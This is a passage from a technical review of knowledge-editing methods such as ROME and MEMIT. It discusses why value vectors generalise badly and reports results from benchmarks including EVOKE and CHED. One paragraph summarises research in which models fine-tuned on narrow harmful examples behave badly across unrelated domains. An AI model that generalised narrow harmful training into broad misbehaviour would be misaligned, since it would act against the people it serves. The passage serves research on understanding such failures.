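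Changing the length of the shift does not solve the problem. Doubling it to (8, 0, 0) restores the new answer after the distracting context, but increases the wrong answer's lead on the other question from 1 to 5. For a shift of the form (x, 0, 0), the answer to the other question is right only if x is below 3, whereas the paraphrase requires x above 3.33 and the distracting context requires x above 5. No value of x gets all four prompts right. In this example, an earlier stop or a tighter clamp could correct the other question only by making the answer to the paraphrase wrong.

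With the shift (4, 1, −1), the model does get all four prompts right. The second entry strengthens "Steve Jobs" on the paraphrase, and the third weakens it on the question about who leads the company. Neither entry affects the output on the edit prompt, so that prompt's part of the loss is the same as for (4, 0, 0). It is also the same for (4, −1, 1), with which the model gets only the edit prompt right.

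A length penalty makes the choice slightly worse. The shift that works, (4, 1, −1), has a length of 4.24, while the one that fails, (4, 0, 0), has a length of 4, so weight decay penalises the working shift more. No other term offsets this. A clamp at length 4 would still allow a good solution, because (4, 1, −1) shortened to that length keeps all four answers correct, although the lead after the distracting context falls to 0.03. The search does not find this solution because moving along the second or third axis does not improve the result on the edit prompt.

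Random prefixes would add several training prompts with slightly different g vectors. If some of those vectors had a positive second entry, the search would also move δ in the direction that helps the paraphrase. The loss still wouldn't include any other question about Microsoft.

### What the linear example leaves out

Many relations do not follow the linear formula. Hernandez and colleagues found that it poorly predicts the model's answers about a company's chief executive, a relation close to the question used above. Even where the formula gets the direction of a change right, it underestimates the size, so they had to multiply W_r by a constant greater than 1. One reason for the underestimate is layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors inside the model. Doubling δ therefore need not double its effect. Over a long shift, g itself is also likely to change.

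The example also treats a distracting context only as a lower starting lead. In a real model, extra text can change the key, so the edit adds less of δ. It can also make later tokens attend less to "Microsoft", which would change g. And with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a shift could raise a third answer above both "Steve Jobs" and its rival.

The theory also simplifies the search. Adam's first update changes every entry of δ by about the same amount, so it does not follow the gradient exactly. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, the cosine between this first step and the gradient would be about 0.8. The rest of the step would go in directions that the edit prompt does not require, and these could help or harm the answers to other questions. This is one way the choice of optimizer and learning rate can affect which solution the search finds.

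### Whether the problem is specific to value vectors

Non-identifiability applies to any method that trains a model on one sentence. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary training, which has no separate search for a value vector. The study used 1,320 texts and found that a model can start to apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. The probability the model assigned to a text's key word before training predicted the strength of this effect.

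Adding more examples may not help if they are all of the same kind. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studies models that behave badly in unrelated situations after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. The models can learn to behave badly only in that domain, but the general solution of behaving badly across domains is more stable and efficient. A companion post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains that the general solution has a lower training loss, even after accounting for the size of the change. When the researchers started from the narrow solution and continued training without a KL penalty, the model went back to the general one. This research concerns broad behaviour rather than single facts, but it supports the idea that training can favour a general rule over a narrow one when both fit the data.

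ROME-style editing differs from fine-tuning in the kind of mistake it favours. Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often gave the new object for other subjects as well as for other questions about the edited subject, whereas ROME's errors were mostly about the edited subject. This is because the key keeps most of δ away from prompts about other companies, but every prompt that begins with "Microsoft" receives it in full.

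Ye and colleagues describe three possible remedies: adding the other kinds of question to the training data, designing better preferences into the method, and training a separate network to learn good preferences. In the linear example, the first remedy could add a loss term that penalizes "Steve Jobs" after "Microsoft is led by", which would make the third entry of δ negative. Adding a paraphrase would make the second entry positive.

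How many prompts this would take in a real model depends on how much the relations overlap. Christ and colleagues compressed the matrices for 47 relations, about 788 million numbers in total, into a network with fewer than a million, without losing accuracy. If many relations share a few properties, one extra prompt could protect the answers to several related questions. But the compressed formulas generalized only to new relations close in meaning to the old ones. A prompt about who leads Microsoft might therefore help with a question about its chairman, but help little with one about its headquarters.

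## Output tests in which the new answer appears out of place

In theory, a vector that fits the edit prompt could still make a model answer "Steve Jobs" to almost any question about Microsoft. Zhang and colleagues built the EVOKE benchmark to measure how often this happens. They edit a model, ask it questions to which the new object is a wrong answer, and record how probable that answer has become.

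### The EVOKE benchmark

EVOKE has six tasks. The first two check that the edit worked, and the other four are what Zhang and colleagues call overfit tasks.

| Task | Example after the Microsoft edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Who is the founder of Microsoft?" | Steve Jobs |
| Paraphrase | "Who established Microsoft?" | Steve Jobs |
| Subject specificity | "When was Microsoft founded?" | 1975 |
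| Relation specificity | "Who is the founder of Amazon?" | Jeff Bezos |
| Multi-hop reasoning | "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | Reed College |
| Prefix distraction | "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon?" | Jeff Bezos |

Many of the prompts are unfinished sentences. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia. The subject-specificity prompt is "The profession of Spike Hughes is", and the relation-specificity prompt is "Max Mosley originates from". The multi-hop question asks which famous food people associate with Hughes's city, and the correct answer after the edit is cheesesteaks. "Philadelphia" is neither a profession nor a food, so an unedited model should almost never give it as the answer to the profession prompt or the food question.

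For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues record the probability of the new object and the probability of the correct answer. On multi-hop questions they also record the probability of the answer that was right before the edit, such as "Harvard". Their main summary figure is the Editing Overfit Score (EOS):

EOS = share of prompts for which P(correct answer | prompt) > P(o* | prompt)

Despite the name, a higher score is better. (The paper's prose sometimes describes the score the other way round, as the share of cases that overfit, but the formula and the tables agree with each other.)

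The score measures only which of two answers is more probable. A model that gives "1975" a probability of 3% and "Steve Jobs" 2% passes, although it will probably output neither. Evaluation therefore also requires the average probabilities.

### Results on GPT-J

On GPT-J, both ROME and MEMIT do very well on the first two tasks. After a ROME edit, the new answer is more probable than the old one in 99.9% of efficacy cases and 99.3% of paraphrases. The overfit tasks look quite different:

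| Task | P(o*), unedited | P(o*), ROME | P(o*), MEMIT | EOS, unedited | EOS, ROME | EOS, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject specificity | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% | 80.35% | 6.77% | 17.69% |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% | 94.16% | 34.91% | 50.49% |
| Prefix distraction | 4.60% | 26.13% | 18.30% | 64.81% | 32.57% | 39.32% |
| Relation specificity | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% | 84.28% | 79.64% | 82.14% |

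The worst results are on EVOKE's 458 other questions about the edited subject. The unedited model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new object on 368 of them, and the ROME-edited model did so on 31. The correct answer's probability fell from 6.95% to 1.80%. It was low before the edit, so GPT-J had often not learned the fact or would have phrased it differently, but that cannot explain why the edited model puts more than half of its probability on a name or a city that doesn't fit the question.

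On the same question about other subjects, ROME raises the new object's probability to only 2.51%. Plain fine-tuning on the same edits raises it to 56.46%, so these questions can expose the error.

The multi-hop results are more mixed. ROME makes "Steve Jobs" far too probable as the name of a university, but it also raises the probability of the correct answer from 5.20% to 17.96% and lowers that of the old answer from 12.61% to 3.65%, so the edited model does use the new fact in some cases. One published example is an edit that moves the Lebanese town of Bhamdoun to Portugal. When the prompt asks for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is located, the ROME-edited model answers "Portugal" and then mentions that the capital is Lisbon. Here the model has output a necessary step toward the right answer in place of the answer itself, whereas "Philadelphia" is not a step toward naming a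 profession. Edited models do better on multi-hop questions in chat format, where they can write out such steps.

Prefix distraction results need careful interpretation because the prompt contains the wrong answer, and even an unedited model sometimes copies it. The task uses the same 10,310 questions as relation specificity, so comparing the two shows the effect of the added sentence. In the unedited model, putting the new fact before the question raises the new object's probability from 0.31% to 4.60%. In the ROME-edited model, it rises from 2.51% to 26.13%, an increase more than five times as large in percentage points. Copying accounts for some of this. The rest is most likely because the added sentence contains the edited subject, so the model computes the new vector at "Microsoft" and later tokens can attend to it, even when the question is about Amazon.

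Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on two other models. ROME raised the new object's average probability on subject-specificity questions from 0.50% to 35.39% on GPT-2 XL and from 0.74% to 21.82% on Llama-2-7B. For relation-specificity questions, the probability stayed at 1.01% on GPT-2 XL and 2.09% on Llama-2-7B.

### Results on newer models

Ye and colleagues reran EVOKE in 2026 on newer models, making one edit at a time. They report an overfit rate, the share of cases in which the new object is more probable than the correct answer. Lower is better, unlike with EOS.

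| Model | Subject specificity: unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Relation specificity: unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.18% | 57.42% | 72.93% | 10.44% | 15.50% | 18.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.40% | 50.87% | 70.31% | 16.16% | 19.39% | 21.15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.33% | 67.25% | 75.33% | 13.79% | 18.35% | 18.60% |

The unedited rows show that most of the 18% to 21% post-MEMIT overfit rate on relation specificity was there before the edit. MEMIT adds 5 to 8 percentage points to that rate, and 68 to 71 points to the overfit rate on subject specificity.

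The subject-specificity figures come from the same 458 questions, so their sampling error is about four points either way, which is small compared with the effect of the edit and smaller than the gap between ROME and MEMIT. Zhang and colleagues found MEMIT to be the milder method on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and credited this to its spreading the change over several layers. But MEMIT is worse than ROME on all three newer models, and in Zhang and colleagues' own results it is worse on Llama-2-7B too, so spreading an edit across layers does not reliably prevent this failure. The settings may be part of the reason. Ye and colleagues report that the norm clamp in their MEMIT setup for Llama-3.1 allows a shift up to four times as long as the original hidden state, whereas the usual limit on GPT-J is 0.75 times.

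*Causal Path Alignment* adds results for two Qwen2.5 models. Its EVOKE figures for GPT-J nearly match Zhang and colleagues' figures for subject specificity, so it seems to use the same questions. After a ROME edit, the new object has an average probability of 16.6% on the 7B model and 18.1% on the 14B model, compared with 53.1% on GPT-J. The correct answer is more probable than the new object in 42.6% of cases on the 7B model and 45.3% on the 14B model, so the problem is much milder than on GPT-J but still causes failures in more than half of the cases. *Causal Path Alignment* reports no scores for these models before editing, so the exact size of the change is unknown.

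### Whether the asymmetry depends on the choice of edits

One weakness of EVOKE is that its two main tasks appear to use different edits. The main part has 1,031 edits with ten relation-specificity questions each, while the 458 subject-specificity questions seem to belong to 458 edits from a different dataset. The facts in the second group could simply be harder to edit cleanly.

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports very similar results on a different set of 1,683 facts. In one example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, and a test prompt is "The color of Eiffel Tower is". After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new object had an average probability of 48.4% on such prompts, and the correct answer had 3.3%. The share of cases in which the correct answer was more probable than the new object fell from 79.7% to 11.9%. On prompts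 about neighbouring subjects, such as the location of the Louvre, it fell only from 82.4% to 79.5%.

*Causal Path Alignment* also reports scores for both kinds of question on a single benchmark of edits derived from CounterFact. Its term for other questions about the same subject is "relation specificity"; EVOKE's is "subject specificity". ROME on GPT-J scored 79.3% on other subjects and 52.8% on other questions about the edited subject. On Qwen2.5-14B the scores were 61.3% and 56.9%, so the edit seems to have harmed other subjects nearly as much as other questions about the edited subject. The asymmetry looks real on most of the models tested, but not all, and it is hard to say more about this exception without scores from the unedited model.

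### What the asymmetry implies about the vector

Suppose an edit changes Microsoft's founder to Steve Jobs. Amazon's key should barely match Microsoft's, so a good score on "Who is the founder of Amazon?" depends mostly on the key. A value vector that encoded "founded by Steve Jobs" and one of the same length that simply promoted "Steve Jobs" would both pass, because the edit would add hardly any of either vector when the model processes the Amazon question. CounterFact's specificity score consists of questions like this one, so ROME could score well on it while failing on over 90% of EVOKE's questions about the edited subject.

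When the question is about Microsoft, the edited layer adds most of δ, and the answer depends on how the later layers use it. The results suggest that δ carries the new object in a form that those layers use for many relations besides the edited one. A bad key match does not explain these results well. In "The profession of Spike Hughes is", some words come before the name, so the key may differ a little from the one ROME used, but a poorer match would normally add less of δ and make "Philadelphia" less likely.

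The relation in the prompt still has some influence on the output. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the new object's average probability after a ROME edit was 99.4% on the edit prompt, 80.3% on paraphrases and 48.4% on questions about the subject's other properties. A complete subject-dominant shortcut would give roughly the same figure for all three. Even so, the new object was more probable than the correct answer on 93% of the EVOKE questions about these other properties. The typical ROME vector on GPT-J therefore seems to promote the new object for almost any question about the subject, but more strongly when the question concerns the edited relation.

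Wang and colleagues also studied how later layers use the vector. The new object tended to be more probable when individual heads' attention to the subject's last token changed more after the edit (the correlation was 0.53 on the subject's other properties). When they restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model, the new object's probability fell by 54.0% in one of their two tests and by 89.6% in the other. The wrong answer therefore depends heavily on later tokens attending too much to the edited subject.

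### What output comparisons miss

All of these tests are run on the model after the weight update, so none of them isolates the target vector. With ROME this is a fairly small problem, because its weight update reproduces the target vector exactly. MEMIT's update does not, so a wrong answer after a MEMIT edit could come from the target vector or from the way MEMIT wrote it into the weights.

With both methods, there may also be no vector at the subject's last token that could change Microsoft's founder and leave everything else about the company alone. In that case, the problem would be the choice to edit at that position, and a better search would not help. EVOKE's baseline results are equally consistent with a search that picks a bad vector and with the absence of a good one. To tell these apart, an experiment has to change the search and keep the position and the weight formula fixed.

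Comparing the probabilities of the original answer and the new object can also miss damage, because a model could start giving a third answer and still pass. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B in one batch and tested it on the same relations for other subjects. The original answer was more probable than the new object in 87.7% of cases, compared with 89.3% before editing, which looks like almost no side effect. But the model's most probable next token was unchanged in only 76.8% of cases.

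The same researchers varied the weight that MEMIT gives to old facts by a factor of 10,000. The comparison score changed by less than three points over the whole range, while agreement on the top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. They also point out that long answers can distort the comparison. After the word "Massachusetts", a model assigns a high probability to "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was, which raises the average probability of the whole answer.

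A good relation-specificity score rules out a large shift towards the new object on other subjects, but not other changes. Two thousand simultaneous edits probably do more damage of this kind than the single edits in Ye and colleagues' tests.

### Negation tests

EVOKE changes the question from the founder to the founding date. The negation tests in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, such as those on Danielle Darrieux's native language, only add "not" to the edited sentence or, in the reverse test, remove a "not" that the edit included. In both cases the new object should not be the answer.

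Liu and colleagues ran these tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine methods: MEMIT and eight related ones, but not ROME. They used four datasets and made 2,000 edits on each, in batches of 100. An answer counted only if every token matched the new object. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3:

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
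|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

On CounterFact, the model gives the new object after "is not" in about seven cases out of ten. The rate varies little across the nine methods, from 66.9% to 76.7%. MEMIT's result on Qwen2.5 is 72.2%, and the reverse test gives 74.4%.

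WikiCounterfact is a clear exception. On this dataset, the word "not" nearly always stops the edited Llama-3 from producing the new object, and the results on Qwen2.5 are similar (14.8% after MEMIT). These figures don't fit the paper's description of all nine methods as collapsing on all four datasets. The exception is weaker by a looser measure. After "is not", the new object is still more probable than the old answer in 80.3% of the WikiCounterfact cases on Llama-3, although some other word is usually the most probable.

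The negation tests' main weakness is the lack of a baseline from the unedited models, since a language model might handle "not" badly even without an edit. Suppose the unedited Llama-3 already completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". Its later layers would then process the sentence the same way with or without "not", and even a perfect vector for the new fact would produce "English" in both cases. The reverse test has the same problem, because a model that ignores "not" would treat an edit to the negative sentence as an edit to the positive one. These results are therefore weaker evidence against the vector than EVOKE's, where the unedited models rarely answered the subject-specificity questions with the new object. The 2,000 edits also complicate the results, because each answer comes from a model that carries many other edits.

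Liu and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer is the word "True" rather than the new object. They gave the edited model a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and told it to reply "True" or "False". They excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. On CounterFact, the MEMIT-edited Llama-3 called 64.6% of the remaining statements true, and Qwen2.5 called 37.3% true, although both models produced the new object on the edit prompt more than 93% of the time. On MQuAKE, the figures were 32.8% and 14.9%.

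This is roughly what we would expect if the vector promotes the word "English" but does little to change what the model treats as true about Darrieux. But the instructions come before the subject's name in these prompts, and Yan and colleagues found that added text can weaken the key match. Some of the rejected statements may therefore result from a failed key match.

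## Output tests in which the old answer returns under new wording or context

After the Microsoft edit, the question "Who established Microsoft?" should produce the same answer as the edit prompt. Published pass rates for such paraphrases vary. Ye and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT pass between 95.1% and 99.4% of EVOKE's paraphrase tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* reports 73.2% for MEMIT on paraphrases with Llama-3-8B, compared with 90.9% on the edit prompt. The two papers define a pass differently, which probably explains most of the gap.

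### Two ways to score a paraphrase

An edited model passes EVOKE's paraphrase test if it assigns a higher probability to the new object (e.g. "Steve Jobs") than to the old one (e.g. "Bill Gates"). *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* uses a stricter rule. The edited model generates up to 50 tokens and passes only if this text includes the new object and never mentions the old one.

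The comparison can pass a model that would output neither answer. If an edit leaves both answers very improbable, comparing them is little better than chance. The same paper scored two other editing methods by both rules after 1,000 edits to Llama-3. MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, passed on 49.3% of paraphrases by comparison and 0.7% by generated text. For IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds the new fact to the prompt, the figures were 72.5% and 0.3%.

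The strict rule has the opposite fault, since it rejects acceptable answers in some of the paper's examples. One edit changes the native language of the actor Jalil Lespert from French to Dutch. The edited model answers "Dutch" but fails because it adds that he understands French well. Another edit turns a bishop into a pope, and the model fails for calling him the bishop of Rome, although the pope holds that title. Other failures are real, as when an edit moves Melilla from Africa to Europe and the model answers "Europe" but then calls Melilla the northernmost city in Africa.

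ROME's results on two older models give the best estimate of how much the choice of scoring rule matters. Zhang and colleagues found that ROME passed 96.3% of paraphrases on GPT-2 XL and 93.6% on Llama-2-7B. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.7% and 68.2% for the same method and models. It used 2,000 edits from CounterFact, which is also a source of EVOKE's paraphrases, and its score appears to require the model to generate the new object. The differences of 23 and 25 points are almost as large as the 26 points between the two MEMIT results on Llama-3 models. They can't come from making many edits at once, because Scialanga and colleagues reset the model after every ROME edit.

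Making 1,000 edits instead of one probably explains less. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous MEMIT edits, the paraphrase score fell only slightly, although that score compares two answers and could hide some of the damage. In Liu and colleagues' negation tests, MEMIT still succeeded on 98.2% of CounterFact's edit prompts after 2,000 edits.

The choice of layers may also matter. MEMIT normally spreads its change over several layers, but *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* uses it to edit only layer 3 of Llama-3. The researchers chose that layer based on results for the edit prompt, general ability and repetition, without considering paraphrases.

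Paraphrasing causes only part of the shortfall. MEMIT already fails 9.1% of the time on the edit prompt, and paraphrasing lowers its success rate by another 17.7 points. On ZsRE, a dataset of questions, MEMIT scores 48.7% on the edit prompt and 44.6% on paraphrases, a drop of about four points.

Simple rewording rarely makes the old answer the model's first choice again. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the old answer remained more likely than the new one in under 1% of paraphrases on Llama-3.1 and in about 5% on Mistral. When an edited model fails to generate the new answer to a paraphrased prompt, it therefore probably gives some third answer in most cases.

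The published scores also average paraphrases that begin with the subject, such as "Spike Hughes is native to", together with paraphrases that put an unrelated sentence first. The added sentence can change the key, so these averages cannot show how often the value vector causes a failure.

### Distracting contexts from Wikidata

The old answer returns more often when the preceding text is about that answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* introduces the CHED benchmark to test this. For each of 21,782 CounterFact edits, the researchers looked up the subject, the old object and the new object in Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and collected the entities directly connected to each. For example, one edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. Magic Johnson is connected to the subject, Michael Jordan, and FIBA, the international basketball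 federation, is connected to the old object, basketball.

Many neighbours are too general to be distracting. "English", for example, appears more than 10,000 times in the collection. The researchers therefore took the ten rarest neighbours of each entity and kept the five most similar to it, as measured by the language model BERT. For each neighbour, GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words, meant to lead naturally into the edit prompt without naming the subject or either object. A separate set of sentences names the subject or one of the objects.

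They chose this selection rule because it reduced MEMIT's success the most, but the choice of rule made little difference. In a trial on 5,000 samples, success after a sentence about a neighbour of the old object was 69.1% with this rule and 71.7% with random neighbours.

The table gives the main results after 1,000 edits, scored by the strict rule.

| Context before the edit prompt | Llama-3, unedited | Llama-3, MEMIT | Mistral, unedited | Mistral, MEMIT |
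|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 1.0% | 86.5% |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 0.9% | 80.1% |
| Names the old object | 0.4% | 46.4% | 0.3% | 50.5% |
| Names the new object | 40.1% | 93.6% | 32.6% | 84.0% |
| Neighbour of the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 1.1% | 78.0% |
| Neighbour of the old object | 0.9% | 72.7% | 1.1% | 71.0% |
| Neighbour of the new object | 13.0% | 88.0% | 11.7% | 81.6% |

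Adding a single sentence that names the old object before the prompt halves MEMIT's success rate on Llama-3. But the strict rule exaggerates this effect because it counts an edit as failed if the old object appears anywhere in the 50 generated tokens. After a sentence about basketball, the model is likely to mention basketball again, even if it first says that Jordan plays soccer.

When the context named a neighbour of the old object, the success rate was 86.5% if only the first 10 tokens were checked, compared with 72.7% for the longer output. If the two tests used the same edits, then in about half of the longer-output failures the model gives the new answer first and mentions the old one later. The paper has no 10-token result for contexts that name the old object itself.

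The controls with random text also use the 10-token output:

| Context | Subject's neighbour | Old object's neighbour | New object's neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHED sentence | 89.6% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Same, with a random word in place of the neighbour | 90.8% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| Random context | 94.6% | 92.4% | 93.4% |

Replacing the neighbour with a random word raises success by less than two points. This difference could be noise, because scores for the random contexts differ by up to 2.2 points even though those contexts have no connection to any of the three entities. The average probability of the new object was also similar in the two cases, at 70.6% after sentences about a neighbour of the old object and 70.0% with a random word in the neighbour's place. It was 78.0% after random contexts.

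These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that the neighbouring words matter more than the rest of the sentence, although those words have a much larger effect when the context comes from the user's turn in a chat. One possible reason is that the rest of the sentence is still about the same topic. For example, a sentence about how somebody changed the way point guards play is still about basketball without the name "Magic Johnson".

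The context words did affect MEMIT's success in two tests with the 50-token output. Sentences built around common neighbours of the old object left success at 88.0%, close to the 90.9% without context, whereas sentences built around rare neighbours lowered it to 72.7%. The neighbour alone, without a sentence, lowered it to 73.2%. A distinctive related word is therefore enough to make the model mention the old object more often somewhere in a long output, but it affects the first few words much less.

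### Why CHED cannot isolate the value vector

A distracting sentence before the subject can change both the key and what later tokens attend to. MEMIT's random prefixes don't prepare its key or value vector for such a sentence.

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* measures both effects. The researchers compared hidden states at the subject's last token across 15 contexts and found that they differed more after a MEMIT edit than before it, especially in later layers. They interpret this as overfitting to individual contexts, but an imperfect key would have the same result, because a context that matches the key well would receive most of δ and others would receive less.

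They also measured which word of the context received the most attention when the model was about to answer. After a MEMIT edit to Llama-3, it was the distracting word, the old object's neighbour, in 59% of cases, only slightly below the 62% before the edit and well above the 21% expected by chance. This makes the distraction of later tokens a plausible cause of failure, although high attention does not prove that the word influenced the answer.

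As a control, the unedited Llama-3 was also tested after a sentence that names the new object, and it gives that false answer and omits the true one in 40.1% of cases. The model learned these facts in ordinary training, without an optimized vector, yet a single sentence can displace them. MEMIT's failure rate after a sentence that names the old object is higher, at 53.6%, but it includes cases in which the model merely mentions the old object later. Much of what CHED measures may therefore be the ordinary influence of context on a language model.

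### Superficial editing

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, study a stronger version of this failure. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one after a prefix designed to bring it back. They used three kinds of prefix:

- a summary of up to three sentences from the Wikipedia article on the old answer
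- the old answer repeated several times, such as "Apple" ten times in a row
- a question that contains the original fact, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

The table gives the share of CounterFact probes on which the edited model's output was the old answer.

| Prefix | Llama-3-8B: ROME | MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B: ROME | MEMIT | Qwen2.5-14B: ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
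| Wikipedia summary | 54.95% | 52.75% | 55.95% | 34.52% | 59.52% | 74.21% |
| Repeated answer | 61.74% | 40.15% | 52.60% | 30.73% | 48.72% | 79.49% |
| Question | 38.37% | 37.21% | 64.20% | 37.04% | 68.48% | 66.30% |

These percentages cover only probes already known to make an edited model return to its old answer, so they do not show how often such a prefix works on a typical edit. Xie and colleagues selected facts that the unedited model knew, edited the model with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept only the probes that brought back the old answer after at least one of these edits. A rate of 55% for ROME means that ROME fails on 55% of those probes.

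The selection cannot fully explain the failures, because PMET and AlphaEdit, which were not used in it, fail even more often. With the Wikipedia prefix on Llama-3, the old answer returned in 70.3% of cases for PMET and 72.5% for AlphaEdit, both of which build on MEMIT. The probes therefore work because of something these editing methods share, or because of a weakness in the model itself.

On ZsRE probes with the Wikipedia prefix, ROME-edited Qwen2.5-7B gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one in 65.8% of cases but generated it in only 39.5%. Comparing probabilities therefore overstates how often the old answer returns on these probes, whereas on paraphrases it made editing look more successful than the generated text did.

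### Where the old answer overtakes the new one

To find where the reversal happens, Xie and colleagues ran an edited model on the edit prompt, first alone and then with the prefix. They then copied one hidden state at a time from the second run into the first. Copying the state at the subject's last token in early layers made the new answer less probable. Copying the state at the prompt's last token had its main effect in later layers, where the old answer became more probable than the new one. They place the reversal in the later layers without narrowing it to one exact layer, but single out the attention block in layer 27 of the ROME-edited Llama-3 as important.

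They also converted intermediate hidden states into word probabilities. At the subject's last token, the prefix lowered the new answer's probability, for example in layers 5 to 15, but the new answer still ranked above the old one. The old answer must therefore reach the end of the prompt in some way that doesn't depend on outranking the new one at that token.

Certain attention heads in later layers seem to bring back the old answer. Xie and colleagues selected heads whose output, converted into word probabilities, gave the old answer a probability above 10%, and set those outputs to zero. In ROME-edited Llama-3, this lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the change did not restore the edit.

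The researchers conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge. But the heads may instead copy the old answer from the prefix, which includes it in all three designs. In that case, they might override a fact learned in ordinary training just as well. Testing unedited models with false answers in the prefix would help distinguish between these explanations.

The key could also explain why the new answer is weaker at the subject's last token. If the prefix lowers α, the edited layer adds less of δ, which would look the same as the suppression that Xie and colleagues observed. They do not measure α, so their results cannot be attributed to the value vector either.

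A researcher could test whether a poor key match causes the old answer to return by leaving the weights unedited and adding the full δ at "Microsoft" in every test prompt, whatever its key. If the old answer still returned after a paragraph about Gates, a poor key match could not be the reason, but if it disappeared, the key would be the likely cause. None of the studies discussed here includes this test. Xie and colleagues come closest, but they copy the subject's state from the prompt with the prefix into the plain prompt. Copying in the opposite direction would show whether a subject state that works on the edit prompt could still produce the new answer when the prefix is present.

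### Prompts that raise doubts

Scialanga and colleagues used two prompt templates on the first 150 CounterFact edits to test whether an edited model keeps the new answer when the prompt disputes it. The first template contains the edited fact, an objection that it cannot be right, and a request to reconsider and give the correct answer. The second contains an assertion that the old answer is right, an apology agreeing with that assertion, and then the question again. The score is how often the model outputs the new object.

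With GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 33.3% on the first template and 14.0% on the second. With Llama-2-7B, it scored 1.3% and 23.3%. SAKE, which changes the hidden state at the end of the prompt instead of the weights, scored at least 92% on both templates.

Low scores on the first template are weak evidence that the old answer has returned. The template does not mention the old answer, and models often respond by repeating the prompt. It also states that the new object is wrong, so a model that follows the instruction should give a different answer. The second template names the old answer and is closer to the prefixes in Xie and colleagues' study. Neither test has a control in which the prompt contradicts a fact that the unedited model already gets right, so the scores do not show whether such prompts change answers about edited facts more easily than answers about unedited ones.

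A mismatched key is less likely to be the whole explanation here. Both templates begin with the edit prompt, so for facts stated with the subject first, the first mention of the subject has the same key as in the edit prompt. The objection comes later, so it cannot change the vector at that position. It can change how the model uses that vector at later tokens, and it can affect the key at the second mention when the template repeats the subject. The result therefore depends heavily on later computation, and even a perfect value vector might not prevent the old answer from returning.

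### Questions that depend on the edited fact

An edited model can also still give the old answer to questions whose answers should change as a consequence of the edit. Scialanga and colleagues tested ROME on 885 edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for such consequences, and reported the share of correct answers for each kind of question.

| Type of question | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
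| Uses another name for the subject | 51.96% | 47.72% |
| Names the subject and adds a second relation | 38.62% | 27.51% |
| Describes the subject without naming it | 16.67% | 8.28% |

Scores are lowest on questions that replace the subject's name with a description, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" for the musician Prince. ROME writes the new value to the key for "Prince", which may have no close match in this question. A failure here is weak evidence about the vector, which may never enter the computation. Using another name for the subject causes a milder form of the same problem.

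Questions that name the subject and add a second relation are more informative, because the edited layer can add most of δ. A wrong answer could still come from a vector that does not support the second step, or from a model that is bad at combining facts. Scialanga and colleagues also found inconsistencies in the dataset, which may lower all the scores.

EVOKE's multi-hop questions distinguish the old answer from other mistakes, which RippleEdits scores do not. Zhang and colleagues found that the unedited GPT-J gave the old answer a higher probability than the correct one on 69.3% of these questions. After a ROME edit, it did so on 19.1%, but it gave the new object a higher probability than the correct answer on 65%. For Llama-2-7B after the edit, the figures were 22.6% for the old answer and 36.0% for the new object. After editing, both models wrongly preferred the new object more often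 than the old answer.

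## Measurements of the vector's size, direction and causal effect

Output tests show which answer an edited model prefers, but different internal faults can lead to the same wrong answer. Researchers have therefore also measured the target value vector and how the model uses it. Measurements of single edits need separate treatment from measurements of sequences of thousands, because thousands of edits change how the model processes all text, while a single edit to a fact about Microsoft should hardly affect sentences about other subjects.

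### Vector lengths in single edits

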